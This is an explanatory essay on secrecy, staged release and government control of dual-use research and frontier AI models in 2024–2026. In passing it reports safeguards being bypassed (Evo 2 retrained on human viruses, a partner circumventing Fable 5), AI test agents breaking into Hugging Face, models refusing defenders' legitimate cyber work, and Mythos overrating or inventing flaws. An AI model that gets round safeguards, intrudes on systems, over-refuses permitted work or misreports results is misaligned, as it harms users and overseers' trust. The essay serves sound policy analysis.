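Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would be a living cell made entirely of reversed molecules.

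In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so the scientists feared that people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists concluded that nobody should create one unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts. The group included David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and Kate Adamala, a biochemist who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

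In 1939 Szilard tried to stop a dangerous line of work by keeping results among a few trusted laboratories. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria instead wanted as many people as possible to hear about the danger. Many groups were openly developing parts of the research for good reasons, and none would stop without knowing why they should. Secrecy also could not have hidden the idea of a mirror organism, which had been public for decades.

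Publishing the warning created an attention hazard, since it told malicious readers about a possible weapon. But the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require a large, expert effort, so the warning was of little use to a terrorist, while biochemists and funders could act on it at once. The same argument would not work for a dangerous virus whose sequence is already online, because the warning might reach someone who could use it.

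Scientists discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms, and the US National Academies began their own review. The US government then addressed the issue in its July 2026 funding policy, where a footnote to the first of seven forbidden outcomes reads, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." Wain-Hobson called the addition excellent. Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against such research and that scientists disagreed about banning it at this stage.

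Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, objected in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were too remote a prospect to justify restrictions that could harm useful chemistry. Others doubted how well a mirror bacterium would survive, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness. The technical report had already concluded that some bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness. But nobody can safely test how a mirror bacterium would fare in the wild, so both sides will probably have to keep relying on inference.

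It is harder to decide where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure cells use to build proteins, would help chemists make mirror-image drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. The scientists who issued the call did not want to end work on mirror molecules. The American footnote forbids the creation of organisms but does not define them or mention ribosomes, so it seems to allow this step. A rule that prohibits only the final step is easy to accept, but it might not take effect until many laboratories have everything else they need. A ban on mirror ribosomes would take effect earlier, but it would also hinder some drug research.

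This is probably the best example so far of what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, because it rules out one narrow thing to prevent a specific harm. It also avoids some of the usual obstacles, since no company sells mirror bacteria and a government would have little reason to want a weapon that might destroy its own crops and people. Specialists in the field identified this as research to give up years before anyone could do it, although Dertouzos had argued that nobody can make such judgments in advance. Still, the scientists have so far given up only something that none of them was able to do. If a mirror ribosome becomes routine and a mirror cell looks like a way to produce drugs cheaply, restraint will be much harder, and there is no system for checking that everyone complies.

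### Genome models and missing viruses

Because the July policy does not restrict most purely computational work, the people who build a biological AI model decide for now what information it should contain. The White House will only convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

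A group led by the Arc Institute in California developed Evo 2, the genome model trained without viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and published its weights in February 2025. EvolutionaryScale had made a similar choice about training data in 2024 for the open version of ESM3, a protein model. But when the research group Epoch AI surveyed about 370 biological models in early 2025, only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Chatbot developers have recently been more careful. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

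Withholding these viruses became more important in September 2025, when a group that included developers of Evo 2 used Evo models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. The virus is harmless to people, but the experiment showed that a model can write a working viral genome if it has learned from suitable examples.

Anyone who has the weights can supply the missing examples. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained Evo 2 on 110 human viruses. The retrained model was weak at picking out variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining therefore got around the safeguard but did not produce a very useful tool.

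Another group, at Princeton, showed that retraining was not always necessary. With carefully chosen prompts, they got the largest version of Evo 2 to produce sequences closely resembling known human viruses in up to 60 per cent of attempts. This is less dangerous than it sounds, because an attacker could already download the sequences of known viruses from public databases. A model would add more danger if it could design a virus that was both new and functional, but neither study tested whether one could.

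Scientists who track human viruses or develop vaccines against them could retrain the model too, so leaving data out of an open-weight model mainly makes more work for everyone. The extra work may still stop someone with little skill. A developer who wanted stronger protection would have to keep the weights private and let approved people use the model under supervision.

Retraining requires data, so some researchers want to restrict the data as well. In 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a five-level scheme for biological data. It would be of little use for the 1918 genome, which is already public. It could do more for measurements that nobody has made yet, such as experiments that test thousands of mutations to see which ones help a virus spread. Those results would improve a model far more than another plain sequence would, and researchers could decide how to share them before the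 first copy left the laboratory. The American government has not adopted the scheme. The NIH is considering tighter access to some research data, but Harvard Medical School's summary describes the draft policy as a way to protect study participants.

### Screening DNA orders, and who may see its weaknesses

A designed sequence has no biological effect until someone turns it into DNA, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and private firms responded by looking for ways to prevent misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Leading companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen both orders and customers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Their software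 generally compared each order with known dangerous sequences.

Researchers at Microsoft suspected that AI could defeat this method. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar, though the protein may still do the same thing. In a study that began in 2023, the researchers used such tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, then tested them on four screening programs. Many got through. The researchers told the software makers and other experts privately, as computer security specialists do when they find a flaw, and helped to improve the programs before publishing. The improved programs caught on average 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been dangerous, or whether the 3 per cent that still got through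 matter.

*Science* published the study in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code, which went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Applicants for this material have to explain who they are and what they intend to do with it, and experts at IBBIS decide whether to approve the request. Approved users agree to conditions, which are stricter for riskier material. The arrangement also includes a procedure for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this.

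Nobody had this kind of system ready for the H5N1 papers in 2012. The Microsoft team arranged a custodian before publication and kept quiet until the software makers could respond. Their case was also easier, because the best claims to the data come from a fairly small number of companies and researchers who work on screening. Public health laboratories in dozens of countries had a claim to the H5N1 results, and an organisation funded by an American technology company might have found them hard to refuse.

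American screening rules are moving in the direction the study suggested. From 13 October 2026, a federal standard was to require companies to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they do not resemble anything on an official list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted eleven days before that date that the promised guidance had not appeared. The NIH has since given its grant holders until July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new policy.

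The government is relying on conditions attached to research money to get nucleic acid orders screened, as it does with risky experiments, so a customer who spends private money can still order from a company that does not screen. The *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* notes that many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily and calls on Congress to require it of the rest.

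## AI companies that withhold their own models

Large AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a government cannot steer them with grant conditions as it steers biologists. They have mostly decided for themselves which models to release. OpenAI's decision in 2019, when it was a research laboratory with no product to sell, was the first to attract wide attention.

### GPT-2 and staged release

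In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, which was new, but it was weak by current standards. On familiar subjects about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Even so, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company published a paper and a model about 8 per cent of the full size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

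OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same thing. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May 2019 OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 in stages, using the model's size as a rough measure of its risk. It published a medium version that month, one about half the full size in August, and the whole model in November. Between stages the company could look for misuse, while outside researchers studied the larger versions under agreements with it. A Cornell group found that 72 per cent of one set of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had chosen the better GPT-2 samples. Another research partner retrained the model to write propaganda for four extremist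 ideologies.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers of similar models, including Hugging Face, also withheld their largest versions, but two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a full-size copy that month. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair built it with no previous experience of language modelling and about $50,000 worth of computing, supplied by Google. They reasoned that a great many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. They had also rebuilt the missing training data from public web links. People were still downloading this dataset nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

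The public had no access to a full-size model for about six months, until the students' copy came out in August. OpenAI released its own three months later and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is more likely to be because GPT-2 was not much use to propagandists, who could already write their own material, than because the delay helped. The students' copy had by then been public for three months without any visible surge in propaganda.

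Critics at the time compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which they said did little damage because everyone knew that pictures could be faked. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, as saying that well-founded forecasts of harm eventually come true, but that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting when the harm will happen and how bad it will be. By 2024, anyone could train a comparable model for about $20.

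### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. It was a general-purpose model, but it was good enough at programming to find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about. The company gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

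Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to scan their own code, examine finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover this use. Amazon and Google would probably have been included in any such programme because they run software that billions of people use, though their inclusion might look like favouritism because both had invested heavily in Anthropic.

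In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in fields such as power, water and health care. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This is a sensible way to ration access, but it leaves out most of the people who need it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools this powerful.

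The early results were large but hard to check. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about nine in ten were real, but they confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical. In the remaining cases, more than a third of those checked, the model had either overrated the flaw or reported one that did not exist.

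Repairs went much more slowly. Of 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had patches by late May. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they could not keep up. Security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was something "fishy" about the data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project a fantastic public-relations move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

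Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of the flaws. By convention, people who discover a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, because publishing an unrepaired flaw is dangerous. But withholding the details also meant that nobody outside the company could check most of its claims while the model was in the news. The software developer Simon Willison was more sympathetic than Schneier, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

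In early June, Anthropic expected its head start to be short, with many other companies having comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic also had less control over its own models than it had seemed to, since the US government issued an export-control order that month suspending access to two newer ones.

### Astra's cyber functions

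OpenAI tried a different arrangement three months later. On 1 September it announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a web page.

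Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, but OpenAI decided to sell Astra and restrict only some of its abilities. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers can use its full abilities, and OpenAI plans to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose them well. Most of the public evidence about Astra comes from OpenAI's own tests, not from defenders who have used it to fix security flaws.

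The public gets far more use out of Astra than it got from Mythos Preview, but Astra is less protected against misuse, because any customer can try to trick it as often as OpenAI's monitoring allows, while people without access to Mythos Preview could not try at all. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters that may catch some of the rest, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

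Refusals also hurt defenders, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person intends to repair it or exploit it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many defenders had been complaining of refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and community banks, local governments, open-source maintainers and others can register for it.

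### Mathematics from an unreleased model

A company can also publish what a model produces while withholding the model itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had not made available to anyone outside the company. In 1940, by contrast, Fermi kept his measurement of carbon secret because the result itself might have helped Germany. A proof about prime numbers is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so OpenAI took little risk by publishing it.

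Mathematics suits this arrangement because readers can check a proof without knowing where it came from. Many of the manuscripts include versions written for Lean, a computer program that verifies each logical step. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean version could contain errors, and mathematicians will have to check those results by hand.

But even a perfect proof does not show how many attempts failed, how much computing the successful ones took or how much people helped. The public has to rely on the company for these facts, which it needs to judge how capable the model is. The manuscripts also advertised a model that was not yet for sale, and every competitor learned from them that a machine could do this work. A company cannot avoid this kind of idea hazard if it wants credit for a discovery.

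### Safety or commercial advantage

A company often has both safety and commercial reasons for keeping a method secret. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training compute out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. People outside the company could not tell how much each reason mattered.

A company's warnings about a model are more credible if it loses something by withholding it. Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for a time, and OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks, which is some evidence that they meant what they said about the danger. This evidence is not conclusive, because selective access also brings publicity and customers. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

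If safety were the main reason for secrecy, companies would presumably be open about harmless things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, from the sources of training data to water use. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how customers used their models and the economic effects of that use.

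Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, acknowledges that the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies that had not taken part before. But some companies did disclose less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025, although it was still one of the three highest scorers. It is hard to see how an attacker could use a carbon emissions figure, but a competitor might use it to estimate the size of the training run.

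Developers are also secretive about safety. Most publish some tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model may have already seen the answers. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM has less to lose because it is not competing to build the most capable models.

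### The case for publishing weights

Companies that publish their models' weights have made a principled case for doing so. In an open letter of July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that they would keep power from collecting in a few companies. He also thought that secrecy would fail against rival states, which are good at espionage and could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. In 2023 the French company Mistral wrote that it wanted to offer a credible alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that keeping technology closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up.

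The history of GPT-2 supports Liang, and Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is probably the best example of an open model helping a defender when closed ones would not. Zuckerberg's claim about scrutiny is weaker than it sounds, because a company can publish weights without explaining how it made them. Wan and colleagues gave three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, an average score of 30, which was below the average for all companies, and Meta's score halved in a year.

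Open-weight developers also have commercial motives. Zuckerberg wrote in the same letter that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so it lost less by giving them away than OpenAI would. Özcan and colleagues add that a free model can attract outside developers and increase demand for a company's other products. Mistral also presents its open models as a way to make France less dependent on foreign AI. Outsiders have as much trouble judging the sincerity of these developers as that of companies that withhold their models, though these motives don't make the developers' arguments wrong.

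The main objection to publication is that it cannot be reversed and that it undoes other people's caution. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Opus 4 private and added safeguards because it could not rule out a serious risk that the model would help people make weapons, including biological ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek published an update to its open-weight model R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. These tests do not measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if it was equally dangerous, Anthropic's precautions gave little protection, because anyone they stopped could use R1 instead.

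Some companies have since moved away from fixed positions on open release. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. A few days later OpenAI published the weights of two new language models, its first such release since GPT-2, after delaying them for safety tests. Its researchers had first retrained the larger model as an attacker might, to see how dangerous they could make it. They concluded that even then it fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

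## US government control of AI model access in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government began helping decide who could use American companies' AI models. It first asked companies to submit their strongest models for testing, then cut off access to two Anthropic models, and by August had written review rules that it would not publish.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the order allowed the government up to 30 days with an unreleased model, after officials had considered 90.

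Federal agencies had 60 days to carry out two main tasks, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that sued for the details. First, they had to create a classified testing process to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. Second, they had to write a voluntary framework for developers, which the order did not require to be classified. A developer that joined would work with officials to find out whether its model was covered. If it was, the government could have exclusive access for up to 30 days, and selected "trusted partners" could then use the model before the public did.

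The order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing of AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute anyway, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But Mondaq pointed out that companies might feel obliged to take part, since refusing could damage their reputation and draw scrutiny on national security grounds.

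### The June export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the company's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

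Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, and left its other models running. It presumably could not check every user's citizenship in one evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed to check users' nationality. On 13 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

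The letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave it the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the methods were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

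This answer is only partly convincing, because the harm from bypassing a model's safeguards depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic had considered Mythos too risky for general sale, and if the other public models were much weaker at hacking, their similar flaws mattered less.

In Congress, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Commerce under secretary Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but S&P Global quoted him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he replied that this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

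In the week of 22 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic had first worked with officials on risks that Gold describes only as "undisclosed". Protect Democracy complained that the government had not published the organisations' names or its criteria for choosing them. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims any power to license models.

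The public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days. Nobody has published evidence that the controls prevented an attack. Such evidence would be hard to obtain because attackers who give up seldom tell anyone. The controls immediately hurt paying customers, including Americans whom the directive did not name. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

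### Whether export law reaches the use of a model

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

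Both grounds concern exports and similar transfers, so the government needed to show that Anthropic was transferring something. This would have been easy if the company had sent the model weights abroad, but the weights stayed on computers under its control, and foreign customers received only answers.

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule may fit Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom presumably work directly with the weights or code. It is much harder to apply to a customer who types a question and never sees either.

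An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the department could have relied on the models' answers instead, since a company clearly releases each answer to the user. The letter instead named the two models without specifying which of their answers might contain controlled information. If the department meant to control answers the models had not yet given, it faced another problem, because its own export bureau has said that potential access does not count as release. The essay raises the alternative of adding the models themselves to the government's list of controlled items.

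The second ground also seems a poor match for the directive. A risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence will obtain a model is a reason to keep it from people connected with those services, but it does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian hospital or a British employee in San Francisco. The government could reply that intelligence services use intermediaries of any nationality, but by that reasoning it could restrict almost any export to anyone.

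The controls ended before a court could settle these questions. The *Progressive* and Fouchier cases had left similar questions open, and the government gave up no power in any of the three. A company that receives another such letter will have to decide within hours whether to obey, with no more legal certainty than Anthropic had.

### The restriction on GPT-5.6

While the controls were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners that the government had approved. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would do so at first, but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

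This time the government needed only a request, not an export order. OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products in one evening, and the same administration's request must have been difficult to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary licensing system. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

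*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Restrictions that last only weeks would probably do little harm to innovation, since a company can keep improving a model that it is not yet allowed to sell. The warning about foreign sales is more persuasive. A business outside the United States that had built its software on Fable 5 lost the model without notice. An open-weight Chinese model may be weaker, but the US government cannot switch off a copy that the business runs on its own machines.

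### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the early August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House held meetings to explain the final version to companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Uninvited companies did not see it, and three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

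Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would store each model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to correct a serious problem.

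The framework leaves out open models and expressly avoids restricting them once they are public. This gap is odd because a check before release is more valuable for an open model, since nobody can recall published weights. The best closed models are usually more capable, which is a reason to test them first, but their lead may be short. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the Commerce Department in August, thought Chinese models might be only three to six months behind the leading American ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, and a voluntary American review would not cover them.

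The government has good reasons to keep part of the system secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, and a foreign government that knew the thresholds would learn what American officials considered dangerous. Hackers who knew the names of trusted partners would know which organisations to break into to use a restricted model, and a company's competitors might learn who its customers are.

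Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the participants' names, and the criteria for giving or refusing access. It says it does not want the classified tests or thresholds. Publishing the rules on how long a review lasts, or how companies can contest a decision, would not help anyone attack a power station. Whether to publish the participants' names is a harder question, but officials could publish the criteria without them.

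Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government chose partners for their importance to security or for their political connections. Protect Democracy argues that courts and Congress cannot check decisions made under rules they have not seen. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how it could use their technology, and TechRadar notes that Trump had also tried to blacklist Anthropic. This does not prove that the June directive was retaliation, and the government soon restricted OpenAI as well, but outsiders cannot rule out retaliation while the criteria are secret.

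Other critics thought secrecy would help the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups from both the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Fortune (2026) described discontent among smaller laboratories. The disadvantage to them is probably small for now, since the framework does not cover most of their models. It will grow if one of them nears the threshold, because its larger competitors will already know what the government expects and how to prepare.

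Secrecy also affects cooperation with allies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework prevented American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the US government's 30 days of access are exclusive, a British safety institute might have to wait until they end to test a model that British people will use.

### The freedom-of-information suit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued them on 1 September. It asked for a quick decision because each new model might go through the review before the public knew how the review worked.

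By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, was surprised by the speed of the response but wrote that it had only "very partly" revealed the framework (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

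On 30 October the government announced that it would withhold all 30 documents it had found in those categories, totalling 60 pages. It had to provide an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

| Withheld records | Length | Date | Main reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity law and internal deliberation |
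| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

The earliest message in the index about trusted partners dates from five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already approving partners without the final rules. The messages went to AI companies and named the partners that the government had cleared for early access. The government argued that the names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies proposed some of their customers and officials decided which ones could use the model.

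Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the review. The only record the government identified on this subject was the draft order from May, which it wrote before Trump signed the final version. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot give the president a power over private companies that no statute grants. The public cannot check whether the draft discusses such a statute.

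The claim about national security is hard to reconcile with what an official told reporters in August, that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government claimed an exemption that applies only to properly classified information, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Either someone classified the framework after August or the official was wrong. Agencies can sometimes classify a document after receiving a request for it, so the exemption may be valid, but the change gives reason for doubt. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

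### Test results and the White House accord

The public also knows little about the reviews' results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or even disclose that a review had taken place. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. He called the process "productive". If officials had found a serious problem and OpenAI had disagreed with them, the public might not have heard about it.

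CAISI, which Kessler had named as the source of the government's independent assessments, used to publish some of its research, but Khanna complained in August that its results were no longer appearing. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, by then renamed, still had no permanent director and that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others thought that closer contact with the president might bring it more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A small office can still run good tests, but outsiders have less reason to trust its conclusions if it neither publishes its work nor operates independently.

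The administration has been more open about a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary promise to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. On 3 December officials met the signatories, who agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord governs how companies supervise themselves, so it does not settle who gets early access to a model.

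The White House had still not published the framework by early December. By then, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had carried out the June order, had lost his job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the same article. They will then be able to subpoena the seven pages, though the administration could fight that in court too.

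## Proposals to classify or ban AI research

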